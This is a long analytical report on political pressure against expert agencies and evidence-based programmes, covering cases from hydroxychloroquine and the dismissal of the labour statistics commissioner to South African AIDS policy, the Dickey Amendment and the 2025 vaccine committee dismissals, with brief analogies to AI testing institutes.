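The largest study, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement. The researchers presented the statements as fictitious so that nobody would mistake them for a real leader's speech. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology, while the pessimistic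 one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers.

Among people who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. Even the balanced statement raised it by 4 points. A politician who wants less regulation would therefore gain rather little from optimistic statements, at least those without a party label. The optimistic and balanced statements also each lowered the share of people willing to sign a petition on the subject by about 3 points. About 43 per cent of all participants said they would sign one, but only around 3 per cent did, so surveys can greatly overstate how many people would act to defend an oversight body.

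In the same survey, only 24 per cent of those who read no statement correctly answered that large language models use prediction techniques. Barber and Pope found that people with little political knowledge were among the readiest to follow Trump. A president might therefore sway opinion more on AI than on, say, taxes, but knowing little about politics is different from knowing little about AI, and nobody has tested whether the second has the same effect.

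Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar effect from good news. They gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment, and the positive messages lowered support for regulation. The experiment did not test how people respond to a political leader.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, did use party labels. Their survey of almost 6,200 Americans described one imaginary candidate to each participant, with a randomly chosen party and position on AI. Voters of both parties favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. Trump voters in strongly Republican states also preferred candidates who opposed the companies. These voters said they would punish a politician for the wrong position, whereas the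 voters who got real letters from their legislators did not punish theirs. Toscano and Stone advise taking people's reports about switching votes "with a grain of salt". Their employer, the Institute for Family Studies, campaigns against one of the policies in the survey, a federal bar on state AI laws. The experiment also measured stated vote choice, so it cannot show whether a candidate's position changed anyone's opinion of AI.

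A further trial, registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, was due to run from August to November 2026. In its design, participants think about AI from the standpoint of different identities, such as their economic identity, and then divide $100 among four organisations. It doesn't test the effect of leaders' statements either.

Opinion polls suggest that attitudes to AI are becoming more partisan. Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Republicans had become more favourable and Democrats much less so, according to the Axios Harris rankings of company reputations (The Washington Times, 2026). Trump returned to office in between, but so much else happened in AI that the timing alone cannot show he caused the split. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025)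 found that the parties were equally worried about AI but differed over regulation. Overall, 44 per cent of Americans had at least some trust in their country to regulate AI effectively, and 47 per cent had little or none.

### Hydroxychloroquine: from a claim to a prescription

The experiments measure what people tell an interviewer, but pharmacy records from the Covid-19 pandemic show what people did after a president promoted a medicine.

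Doctors had long used hydroxychloroquine and the closely related chloroquine against malaria, and hydroxychloroquine also treats lupus. On 19 March 2020 Trump told a White House briefing that the drugs could be a "game changer" against Covid-19 and wrongly suggested that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, had approved them for that use. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, told the same briefing that the drugs needed a clinical trial. The next day Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease scientist, said that the evidence for them was anecdotal. On 21 March Trump promoted hydroxychloroquine again on Twitter, this time in combination with an antibiotic.

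In a 2020 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Michael Liu and colleagues counted Google searches by Americans looking to buy chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine. After Elon Musk endorsed the drugs on 16 March and Trump did so on 19 March, these searches rose 442 per cent above the expected level for chloroquine and 1,389 per cent above it for hydroxychloroquine.

Prescriptions rose too. Muthiah Vaduganathan and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that pharmacies filled nearly 46,000 short prescriptions for the two drugs in the week of 15 to 21 March, up from about 2,200 a week. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that doctors in specialties that rarely prescribed the drugs wrote 1,143 new prescriptions for them in February and 75,569 in March.

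Trump cannot have caused all of this. He spoke only on the Thursday of that peak week, and Musk, a widely publicised French study and general fear of the virus also contributed. Nobody could randomise who heard the president. Still, a prescription needs a doctor's signature, so the excitement had reached doctors as well as the public.

On 28 March, nine days after the briefing, the FDA issued an emergency use authorisation for the drugs. Such an authorisation is temporary and requires less proof than ordinary approval, because the agency need only find it reasonable to believe that a product may be effective. This one covered donated supplies in the national stockpile, for hospital patients who could not join a trial. On 24 April the FDA warned against using the drugs outside hospitals or trials because they could disturb the heart's rhythm.

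Trial results came out in June. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, doctors gave hydroxychloroquine to 1,561 randomly chosen hospital patients and ordinary care to 3,155 others. Within 28 days, 27 per cent of the first group had died and 25 per cent of the second. The difference could be due to chance, but the result ruled out any large benefit. An American trial found that the drug did not reliably prevent illness in people recently exposed to the virus. Not all the evidence against the drug was sound, and *The Lancet* retracted one alarming study in early June because nobody could verify its data. On 15 June the FDA withdrew the authorisation, concluding that the drugs were unlikely to work and that their possible benefits no longer outweighed their risks.

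The FDA therefore gave way to a limited extent in March and corrected itself in less than three months. In 2022 the Democratic majority on a House subcommittee reported that Peter Navarro, a White House adviser, and others had pressed the agency after June to authorise hydroxychloroquine again. The agency did not do so. It kept its powers, but public confidence in its independence was weak by the autumn. In a poll by the health research group KFF in September 2020, 62 per cent of Americans worried that political pressure would make the FDA rush its approval of a vaccine. Hydroxychloroquine was only part of the reason for this weak confidence, because Trump had also promoted other treatments by then.

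### The removal of Rick Bright

Rick Bright ran the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the federal office that funds the development of drugs and vaccines for emergencies. In April 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services removed him and moved him to a narrower job at the National Institutes of Health. In a whistleblower complaint that May, he alleged that the department had punished him for resisting its efforts to make chloroquine widely available without good evidence. By his account, officials wanted to supply the drug to people outside hospital, and he and others promoted the emergency authorisation as a safer compromise. Shortly before his removal, he had given a journalist documents about the dispute.

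The department replied that Bright had asked the FDA for the authorisation. That is true, but it is consistent with both the department's account and his own, in which the request was a compromise. It is harder to tell how much the dispute over hydroxychloroquine contributed to his removal, because his complaint also described years of conflict with his superior over contracts and an argument about the mask shortage.

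According to Bright's lawyers, the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, found reasonable grounds to believe that the department had retaliated against him, and recommended putting him back in his post while it investigated. The department didn't do so. He resigned from the government in October 2020, and the department settled with him in August 2021, after Biden had become president.

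In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined four health bodies, including the FDA and the office that oversees BARDA. None had procedures for reporting political interference, and some employees said they had kept quiet about what they saw because they feared retaliation.

BARDA itself did well. A 2006 law established it, and Congress gave it billions of dollars during the pandemic. Measuring only its budget and survival would miss what happened to its director.

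### Hurricane Dorian and the map

On the morning of 1 September 2019, with Hurricane Dorian over the Bahamas, Trump wrote on Twitter that Alabama was among the states likely to be hit harder than expected. Some earlier forecasts had given a corner of Alabama a small chance of strong winds, but by that morning the danger had moved east. About twenty minutes later, the National Weather Service office in Birmingham told the public that the storm would not affect Alabama. The forecasters later said they had been answering worried callers and did not know the president had started the rumour.

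Trump kept to his claim, and on 4 September he showed reporters an official forecast map from the previous week on which somebody had extended the danger zone into Alabama with a black marker. His acting chief of staff, Mick Mulvaney, asked the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, why the forecasters seemed to have contradicted the president. Ross's department oversees the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which includes the weather service. On 6 September NOAA issued an unsigned statement criticising the Birmingham office for speaking "in absolute terms". *The New York Times* reported that Ross had threatened to dismiss senior officials, which he denied.

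The weather service's director, Louis Uccellini, publicly praised the Birmingham forecasters three days later, and NOAA's acting chief scientist, Craig McLean, asked for an investigation. A panel of the National Academy of Public Administration concluded in 2020 that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, and its communications director had broken the agency's scientific integrity policy. The Commerce Department's inspector general also criticised how the department had produced the statement.

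The forecasters kept their jobs, and the weather service kept its mandate. Dorian missed Alabama, so within days anyone could see that the forecasters had been right, which must have helped them. A testing institute that warns about an AI model may wait years for an equally clear result, or never get one, especially if the developer fixes the fault.

Later events were less reassuring. The administration replaced McLean as acting chief scientist in the autumn of 2020, after he had asked new political appointees to acknowledge the integrity policy. Jacobs kept his post, and in 2025 Trump nominated him to lead NOAA and the Senate confirmed him. That summer NOAA put two officials who had been involved in the Dorian investigation on leave, citing reasons unrelated to the investigation.

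### David Nutt and the classification of cannabis

Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs recommends how strictly the law should treat each drug. In 2008 most of its members wanted cannabis to stay in class C, the least serious category. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved it up to class B, arguing that stronger varieties and doubts about their effect on young people's mental health justified caution. She rejected the advice openly. The council's report remained public, and she defended her decision in Parliament.

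The council's next chairman, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, continued the argument in a journal article in early 2009 that compared ecstasy with horse riding. He estimated that riding caused serious harm about once in 350 outings, compared with once in 10,000 uses of ecstasy. Smith told him to apologise. In a lecture that July, he ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis and accused politicians of distorting the evidence. After a research centre published the lecture in October, the new home secretary, Alan Johnson, asked him to resign.

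Johnson argued that an official adviser cannot also campaign against government policy, because the public will no longer know what the government's message is. Nutt replied that he had given an academic lecture about his own subject. Both descriptions are partly true. The lecture presented evidence about harm, which was Nutt's job, but it also criticised the decision on cannabis, which was for ministers to make. Johnson did not change or hide any of the council's findings, but other scientists could hardly have missed the warning to them.

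Five more council members resigned within a fortnight. Their resignations mattered more than they would have on an ordinary committee because the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 obliges ministers to consult the council before they change a drug's classification. The law also reserved seats for professions such as pharmacy, so the government needed a working council with the right members. In March 2010 the government published principles promising to respect advisers' academic freedom and independence.

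The council survived with its main duties intact, and cannabis stayed in class B. But Parliament abolished the reserved seats in 2011, which made it harder for a few resignations to disrupt the council's work. Nutt set up an independent committee with several former colleagues, which became a second source of the public disagreement that ministers had wanted to reduce.

### The labour statistics commissioner

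The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a monthly estimate of jobs gained or lost. On 1 August 2025 it reported a gain of only 73,000 jobs for July and cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, whom the Senate had confirmed by 86 votes to 8 the year before. He claimed, without offering evidence, that the numbers were rigged to make him and the Republicans look bad.

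The bureau routinely revises its job estimates. It surveys employers every month, publishes a first estimate from the replies that arrive in time, and revises it twice as late replies come in. Once a year it also checks its totals against tax records that cover nearly all jobs. The downward revisions for May and June were unusually large, but career staff produce the estimates, and the commissioner does not see them until they are nearly ready for release. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

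In September 2025 the annual check suggested that the bureau had overstated job growth in the year to March by 911,000. The White House took this as proof that Trump had been right. Such a large error is a fair criticism of the survey, but the bureau found and published it itself, which is hard to reconcile with rigging.

McEntarfer's deputy, William Wiatrowski, took over, and the bureau went on publishing, though it never produced an unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown had stopped the interviews. Trump first chose E. J. Antoni as the new commissioner. Antoni was an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. Economists of both parties objected, and the White House withdrew his name at the end of September. In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau's staff.

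The law gives the commissioner a four-year term "unless sooner removed", so it offered her little protection. The bureau kept its legal duties, but its credibility is harder to judge because doubts about its figures had more than one source. Employers had become less willing to answer surveys well before August 2025, and favorable figures after the dismissal were bound to make some people wonder whether the next commissioner would have felt safe publishing unfavorable ones.

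### From belief to the fate of an agency

The experiments measure belief and the prescription studies measure behaviour, but none of them test whether a leader's claim changes an agency's chances of survival. To connect belief or behaviour with survival, researchers would also have to show that a change in public opinion leads a government to protect or weaken an agency.

The disputes suggest that a leader's claim can affect officials more directly, without first changing what the public believes. A leader makes a claim, an official or an official source contradicts it, and the leader or his staff turn against the people responsible. Bright, Nutt and McEntarfer lost their posts, but their organisations continued. A leader's claim can also change what an organisation does without closing it, as the FDA's authorisation suggests. President Thabo Mbeki's doubts about AIDS drugs did this on a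 far larger scale in South Africa.

These cases don't show how often contradicting a politician has consequences for an agency, because they are well known for having become public rows. Agencies often contradict politicians without consequences, as Britain's Food Standards Agency did over organic food, and few people remember it. Other officials may keep a finding to themselves because they expect trouble, which leaves no dispute to record. To estimate the risk, a study would have to start with every occasion when an agency's findings conflicted with a leader's claim, including those when the agency stayed silent, and then track what happened to its staff and budget.

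## Evidence-based programmes that governments reversed

When a government ends a programme that evidence supports, the harm is usually hard to count. South Africa under President Thabo Mbeki is an exception, because researchers have estimated how many people died while his government resisted AIDS drugs. His government blocked a programme rather than ending one. In the other five cases, all American, the government turned against something it had already set up: two research agencies, a line of research on gun injuries, a set of grants and a committee of vaccine advisers.

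### South Africa and antiretroviral drugs

By 1999 randomised trials had shown that zidovudine (AZT) helped people with AIDS and made pregnant women less likely to pass HIV to their babies. Nevirapine was simpler to give, because the mother needed one tablet in labour and the baby a few drops within 72 hours. In a trial among breastfeeding women, it cut transmission by 47 per cent compared with a very short course of AZT. South Africa's drug regulator, the Medicines Control Council, registered nevirapine in 1998 and approved it for use at birth in 2001. The manufacturer offered it to the government free for five years.

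South African President Thabo Mbeki said in 1999 that AZT was toxic and that the government would not supply it. He then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. According to the Harvard School of Public Health, he also called the drugs an effort by the West to weaken his country. His health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, needed no new law to restrict nevirapine. In August 2000 she confined it to two research sites in each province, which together handled about a tenth of births in public hospitals. Public doctors elsewhere could not prescribe it, though private doctors used it freely.

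The Treatment Action Campaign, an activist group, took the government to court in August 2001. In *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (No 2)*, decided by the Constitutional Court of South Africa in 2002, the government's case differed considerably from the president's. Its officials accepted that nevirapine reduced HIV transmission at birth, but gave four reasons for restricting it. Breastfeeding might infect babies whom the drug had protected, so mothers would also need formula milk and advice. The virus might become resistant, the drug might be unsafe, and hospitals lacked the staff and money for a full package of care. Neither the national minister nor any of her provincial colleagues signed a sworn statement defending the policy.

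The judges found that nevirapine would save many babies even if their mothers breastfed. They thought any drug resistance would probably be temporary and was a small risk compared with a fatal infection. The only evidence of harm came from long-term use, and the government was already giving the drug to thousands of mothers at its research sites. The judges took the shortage of counsellors more seriously, but they saw no reason to withhold nevirapine from hospitals that already had counsellors. In July 2002 they ordered the government to lift the restriction without delay. They chose not to supervise the change, because the government had always obeyed the court's orders.

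The ruling covered births but not the treatment of adults, and the cabinet approved a national plan for adult treatment only in November 2003. Progress was slow even for births, and in 2005 fewer than 30 per cent of the women who needed preventive drugs got them.

*Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues, 2008) compares the treatment people received between 2000 and 2005 with what the researchers thought the government could reasonably have provided. For each year, they multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the gap between the two. In 2004, for example, about 320,000 people died of AIDS. Roughly 10 per cent of those who needed treatment were getting it, and the researchers judged that the government could have reached 40 per cent. Multiplying the 30-point gap by 320,000 deaths gives 96,000 avoidable deaths. The total for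 the six years is 334,300, and at an average of 6.7 extra years of life per patient, about 2.2 million years of life were lost.

The researchers made a similar calculation for babies. They assumed that mothers infected 60,000 babies a year and multiplied that number by the gap in coverage and by nevirapine's 47 per cent effectiveness. This gave about 35,500 avoidable infections. Each infection shortened a life by an estimated 45 years, for a total of 1.6 million years lost.

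The estimated number of deaths depends mainly on how much treatment was feasible. Chigwedere and his co-authors assumed that coverage could have risen from 5 per cent in 2000 to 50 per cent in 2005, well below the 85 per cent that Botswana reached and the 71 per cent in Namibia. If South Africa could have reached only 40 per cent by 2005, the estimate falls to 226,800 deaths, and if it could have matched Namibia, the estimate rises to 503,300. Botswana had fewer than two million people and South Africa more than forty million, so the comparison doesn't prove that South Africa could have moved as fast. The researchers also attribute the whole gap to the government, although a willing government might have fallen short of 50 per cent too. "Lives lost" here means people who died several years earlier than they would have with treatment, since the calculation does not assume that treatment would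 have given them a normal lifespan.

The economist Nicoli Nattrass had earlier estimated that 343,000 deaths could have been prevented between 1999 and 2007 if the whole country had used the drugs at the same rate as the Western Cape, a province that defied national policy. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* reports both estimates. The two totals are similar partly by coincidence, because her period is three years longer. Still, both methods put the deaths in the hundreds of thousands, and even the lowest variant is over 200,000.

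Mbeki left office in September 2008. His successors expanded treatment until South Africa had the largest HIV treatment programme in the world.

### The agency that questioned back surgery

The US Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) in 1989 to study which medical treatments work. The agency also paid panels of clinicians and other experts to write guidelines for doctors. In December 1994 it published a guideline on lower back pain, which advised that most people with uncomplicated back pain did not need surgery. An agency-funded research team had found no evidence to support spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae, and had found that complications were common.

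The agency's method was sound, though its guidelines had faults. Jaggar (1995), in *Practice Guidelines*, told a House subcommittee on behalf of Congress's auditors that users praised the thorough literature reviews and the mixed panels. The back-pain panel included orthopaedic specialists, a chiropractor, a nurse and a patient. But doctors found the guidelines too long and sometimes unclear. One said a full guideline took about five hours to read. The depression guideline was 327 pages long, while a large health plan had covered the same subject in 44 pages.

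Back surgeons had a more direct complaint, that insurers might use the conclusions to stop paying for fusions. The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record* quotes a history of the campaign that followed. A committee of the surgeons' society attacked the research in a medical journal. Neil Kahanovitz, a back surgeon in Virginia, founded the Center for Patient Advocacy, which organised letters to Congress. One of the congressmen he won over employed one of his patients. Meier recalls in *New Effort Reopens a Medical Minefield* that Medtronic, a maker of surgical devices, also sued to stop the guideline's release, and lost.

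House Republicans, who had won their majority in November 1994, tried to end the agency's funding in 1995. They said it supported unsound research and wasted public money. Congress then cut its budget by 21 per cent, from $159.4 million in 1995 to $125.2 million in 1996, according to the official figures in AHCPR's *Appropriation History Table* (1998). The cut was severe, at nearly six times the roughly $6 million a year that the agency spent directly on guidelines. Many accounts, including Managed Care (1999) and Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Undergoes Reconstructive Surgery*, say instead that Congress halved the budget.

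Jaggar's testimony shows that users had complaints about the guidelines. In July 1995 the agency planned to respond with shorter guidelines and permanent panels. In April 1996, after Congress had threatened to close the agency, it stopped writing guidelines altogether. Its head, Clifton Gaus, explained that staff had consulted widely with the people who used them. The threat from Congress probably influenced the decision more than complaints about the five-hour reading time.

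The effect on patients is uncertain. Richard Deyo, who helped to write the back-pain guideline, later found with colleagues that the rate of lumbar fusion operations in the United States rose by 220 per cent between 1990 and 2001, and grew fastest after 1996. Regulators approved a new type of spinal implant in 1996, so the loss of the guidelines can explain only part of the increase, if any.

By 1997 AHCPR had regained 90 per cent of its 1995 funding. In June 1996 a House subcommittee had cut $19 million from the agency's next budget but restored it the same day, after what AHCPR's *Media Advisory Regarding FY97 Funding for the Agency for Health Care* (1996) called broad support from the health care industry. *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (2003) records that Congress reauthorised the agency in 1999 with overwhelming support, as the Agency for Healthcare Research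 and Quality (AHRQ). The new law dropped the word "policy" from the agency's name and barred it from mandating national standards of clinical practice.

AHRQ had a budget of $479 million for fiscal 2026, only 3 per cent less than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) Budget* (2026). But in the spring of 2025 the health department had dismissed a large share of the agency's staff and announced that it would merge the agency into a new office.

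### Congress closes its own technology office

The Office of Technology Assessment lost its funding in the same year that AHCPR nearly did. It had about 140 permanent staff and wrote long reports for congressional committees on subjects from acid rain to computer security. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw it. Supporters credited it with large savings, including $368 million from its criticism of a plan to buy computers for the Social Security Administration, though they had reason to choose favourable examples.

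Some of the office's work had annoyed conservatives. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, concluding that President Reagan's planned missile shield had almost no chance of protecting the whole country. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, and the office refused. But the closure came eleven years later, in 1995, and the new Republican leaders gave other reasons for it. They had promised to cut government and wanted to begin with Congress. They also argued that the office was slow and that other bodies could do its work.

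The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in September 1995. The House had voted in June to keep a smaller version, with some Republicans in favour, but the Senate would not agree, and the next spending bill funded only the office's winding up. Closing it saved about $22 million a year, less than 1 per cent of what Congress spent on itself.

Nobody has measured what Congress lost when it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress could still ask the National Academies or its own research service for advice, and researchers have no comparison case. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, but it has not restored the office either. The House voted to give it $6 million in 2019, but the Senate did not agree. That year the Government Accountability Office set up a larger science and technology team, which now does much of the same kind of work.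 By contrast, Congress has kept funding the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) every year since the agency's funding authorisation lapsed in 2005. These two cases suggest that annual funding matters more to an agency than legal authorisation.

### Gun-injury research after the Dickey Amendment

In 1993 Arthur Kellermann and colleagues published a study of homicides in the home, with money from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They compared 388 households where a killing had taken place with similar households nearby. Homes with a gun had 2.7 times the odds of a homicide, after adjustment for factors such as drug use and previous violence. Critics pointed out that people in danger are more likely to buy guns, and that the adjustment might not have fully removed this effect. The objection was reasonable, and answering it would have required further research.

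The National Rifle Association, which campaigns for gun owners, wanted Congress to abolish the CDC's injury centre. Congress kept the centre, but the spending law it passed in 1996 included a clause by Representative Jay Dickey of Arkansas that barred the centre from using its money "to advocate or promote gun control". Dickey and his allies argued that the CDC was presenting advocacy as science.

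That wording still allowed research on questions such as whether guns in the home raise the risk of death, provided that the CDC did not campaign on the answer. But Congress also took $2.6 million from the centre's budget, exactly what the centre had spent on gun-injury research the year before, and redirected the money to work on brain injuries. CDC managers took this as a warning. They could not tell which findings Congress might regard as advocacy, and they had the rest of the centre to protect. For years they funded almost no research on guns, and *The New York Times* reported in 2011 that the agency gave the gun lobby advance notice of studies as a courtesy. The clause therefore deterred far more research than it prohibited, mostly through the agency's own later decisions.

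In 2017 David Stark and Nigam Shah compared federal research funding for the leading causes of death in America. Research on gun violence received 1.6 per cent of the money expected from its death toll. The Dickey Amendment did not cause all of that shortfall, since the $2.6 million spent before it was already very little for a cause of more than 30,000 deaths a year.

Dickey changed his mind, and in 2012 he and Mark Rosenberg, who had run the CDC's injury centre, wrote that the government should fund the research. After a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Congress stated in 2018 that the CDC was free to study the causes of gun violence, although Dickey's clause is still in the law. For fiscal 2020 Congress provided $25 million, split equally between the CDC and the National Institutes of Health. It provided the same amount each year through fiscal 2025, by which time inflation had reduced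 its value by about a fifth. In April 2025 the government dismissed many of the injury centre's staff.

### Grants to prevent teenage pregnancy

Congress started the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program in 2010 with about $110 million a year. Most of the money went to organisations that repeated projects which had already worked in a careful study, and a smaller part paid for testing new ideas. Of the 41 evaluations the government published from the first round of grants, 12 showed a benefit. A sceptic would conclude that most projects had failed, though few social programmes undergo such strict testing, and those that do often show no effect.

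In July 2017 the health department told 81 organisations that their five-year grants would end in June 2018, two years early. The notices gave no reason. Officials later said publicly that the programme did not work, citing the evaluations that found no benefit. A month before the notices, the department had appointed Valerie Huber, who had led a national group promoting abstinence education, to a senior post.

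The department's rules allowed it to end a grant early only on limited grounds, such as the organisation's failure to keep to the grant's terms. Several groups sued. The department's lawyers argued that it had only shortened the project period, but in the spring of 2018 federal judges in Washington DC, Maryland and Washington State rejected that argument. In June one of those judges, Ketanji Brown Jackson, extended the protection to the organisations that had not yet sued.

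Because the grants continued, there was little damage to measure, but a later study suggests what ending them might have meant for teenage births. Nicholas Mark and Lawrence Wu compared counties' birth rates before and after this kind of federal money arrived, and in 2022 estimated that it had reduced births to teenagers by about 3 per cent. The effect was modest, and teenage births were falling quickly across the country anyway. In 2018 the department also tried to rewrite the terms for new grants to favour abstinence, and a court set aside part of that change too.

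### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the CDC on who should get which vaccines. Unlike the votes of most advisers, its votes have direct effects. They determine which vaccines a federal programme buys for about half of American children. Once the CDC accepts a recommendation, most private insurers must also cover the vaccine without charge.

On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had campaigned against vaccines for years, dismissed all 17 members of the US vaccine advisory committee. He said that conflicts of interest had destroyed public trust in it. But Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found that the share of members reporting a conflict had fallen from over 40 per cent in 2000 to about 5 per cent in 2024. Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor whose vote had helped to confirm Kennedy, had told the Senate that Kennedy promised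 to keep the committee's recommendations unchanged. That promise was not legally binding, and the members' fixed terms did not protect them, because the secretary appoints members and can remove them.

Kennedy named eight replacements two days later, several of them known critics of vaccine policy. In December 2025 the new committee voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending that every baby get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth. If the mother had tested negative for the virus, the parents would now decide with a doctor. The original policy covered every newborn because tests miss some infected mothers and hospitals sometimes lose or misread results. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of diseases against which it recommended vaccinating all children from 17 to 11, without consulting the new committee. The CDC's director, Susan Monarez, had lost her job in August 2025. She testified that Kennedy had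 told her to approve the committee's recommendations in advance and that she had refused.

The medical consequences are hard to measure so soon, partly because hepatitis B caught in infancy can take decades to cause liver cancer. The United States had over 2,000 measles cases in 2025, more than in any year since the early 1990s, but the largest outbreak began in Texas in January, before Kennedy took office. The institutional effects came faster. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule, and the main association of health insurers promised that its members would keep covering the vaccines on the earlier schedule until the end of 2026. Groups of states also began issuing joint advice, so parents received official recommendations that differed by state.

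The Academy and other medical groups also sued. In March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, suspended the appointments of 13 of the new members, along with the committee's votes and the January changes. He found that Kennedy had probably broken the law that requires advisory committees to have a fair balance of views. The order was preliminary and did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members.

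### Comparing means of reversal and recovery

| Programme | How the government reversed or blocked it | Who pressed for this | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevirapine in South Africa | The health minister limited supply | The president | Access at births, by court order, though slowly |
| AHCPR | Congress cut its budget by 21 per cent | Back surgeons | The budget and a new name, without guidelines |
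| Office of Technology Assessment | Congress stopped paying for it | The new majority in Congress | Similar work at another agency |
| Gun-injury research | Congress added a clause and moved $2.6 million | The gun lobby | $25 million a year from fiscal 2020 |
| Teenage pregnancy grants | The health department shortened them | Supporters of abstinence education | All the grants, within a year |
| Vaccine committee | The health secretary dismissed every member | The secretary and other vaccine critics | The earlier schedule, provisionally |

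The easiest way to reverse a programme is for a minister to act alone. Tshabalala-Msimang made an announcement, the American health department sent out notices and Kennedy dismissed a committee in a day. None of them had to persuade a legislature. But people who lose from a minister's decision can challenge it in court, and in all three cases judges ruled against the government within about a year. The South African ruling relied on everyone's constitutional right of access to health care, and the American rulings relied on the department's own rules and on a law about committees. In each case the government had to give reasons for its decision, and those reasons proved weak.

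Congress needs more votes to act, but American courts will not order it to fund a programme. The Office of Technology Assessment never reopened, and gun research went more than twenty years without dedicated funding. Of these cases, the Dickey Amendment probably achieved the most for the least political effort. Politicians did not have to forbid the research, because one ambiguous clause and the loss of $2.6 million made the agency's managers nervous enough to restrict it themselves.

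Back surgeons and gun groups, which were organised and stood to lose from research, played a large part in two of the cases. When research threatens the income of a small group, each member has a good reason to lobby, while the many patients or taxpayers who would benefit are mostly unaware of it. This explains the other cases less well. No industry wanted South African babies to go without nevirapine, which its manufacturer was giving away, and no lobby was behind the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment. A leader's own convictions or a party's promise to cut spending can be enough to reverse a programme.

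Recovery also seems to depend on organised losers, in this case the people harmed by the reversal. The pregnancy grant-holders had contracts to defend, the Treatment Action Campaign had members who were dying, and AHCPR had researchers and health companies that used its work. But the Office of Technology Assessment's users were members of Congress, who were closing it. An AI testing institute is in a position similar to that office's, since it reports largely to officials and has few grant-holders who would go to court for it. Its most powerful outside users are the developers whose models it tests.

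Programmes and agencies that recovered often regained only part of what they had lost. AHCPR recovered after it gave up the guidelines that had caused the trouble, but its later budgets do not show that loss. AHCPR's survival fits Greasley and Hanretty's suggestion that some bodies last because they comply.

### The programmes missing from the list

Like the disputes over Bright, Nutt and McEntarfer, these six cases cannot show how often an unwelcome finding leads to trouble. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 agencies publish findings that anger an organised profession and five of them lose their funding. A historian who studies only those five will find an angry profession behind every one, and may conclude that such anger usually ends an agency's funding, when the real risk is 5 per cent. Comparing how well the six recovered is somewhat safer, because some recovered better than others.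 But programmes that vanished without a lawsuit or a campaign leave few documents, so the list probably still over-represents recoveries.

Some programmes that survived similar disputes are easy to find. In 1993, two years before the surgeons' campaign, eye surgeons attacked AHCPR over a study of cataract operations. They never tried to cut the agency's budget, and they lost interest in the dispute when its data helped them rebut a claim that many such operations were unnecessary. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that AHRQ supports, advised against routine mammograms for most women in their forties. The health secretary distanced herself from the advice, and Congress told insurers to disregard it. The panel kept working, and its funding has been $12 million a year since at least 2022. Like the back-pain dispute, both episodes involved organised doctors or patients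 and an unwelcome finding, but neither ended a programme.

Retelling also adds bias, because the more dramatic version of a story tends to last longer. A 21 per cent cut has been retold as a cut of half, and a ban on advocacy as a ban on research. Such errors make political attacks look more destructive than they were and hide how much the agencies' own caution contributed to the damage.

Lists of attacks on science also rarely include justified endings. Governments sometimes stop a programme because new evidence has gone against it, as the American drug regulator did with hydroxychloroquine. The American swine flu programme of 1976 is an unusually clear example. That February, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that resembled the one thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic. Tests showed that it had infected perhaps 200 others at the base. The vaccine committee that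 Kennedy would dismiss half a century later recommended preparing to vaccinate the whole population. President Gerald Ford announced the plan on television in March, and vaccination began in October.

More than 40 million people received the vaccine. In late autumn, doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in people who had recently been vaccinated. The CDC found more cases than it would normally expect, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December. Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues later estimated that the vaccine had caused just under one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. That risk might have been worth taking against a real pandemic, but there was no sign of one by December, and none came.

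Ford had tied his reputation to the programme, but his own officials stopped it within weeks of the first reports. They had the evidence before they decided, and they published it. In the pregnancy-grant case, the department sent the notices first and defended them with evidence afterwards. The order of events helps show whether a reversal follows from evidence, but it is not conclusive, because a government can commission a convenient study before it acts.

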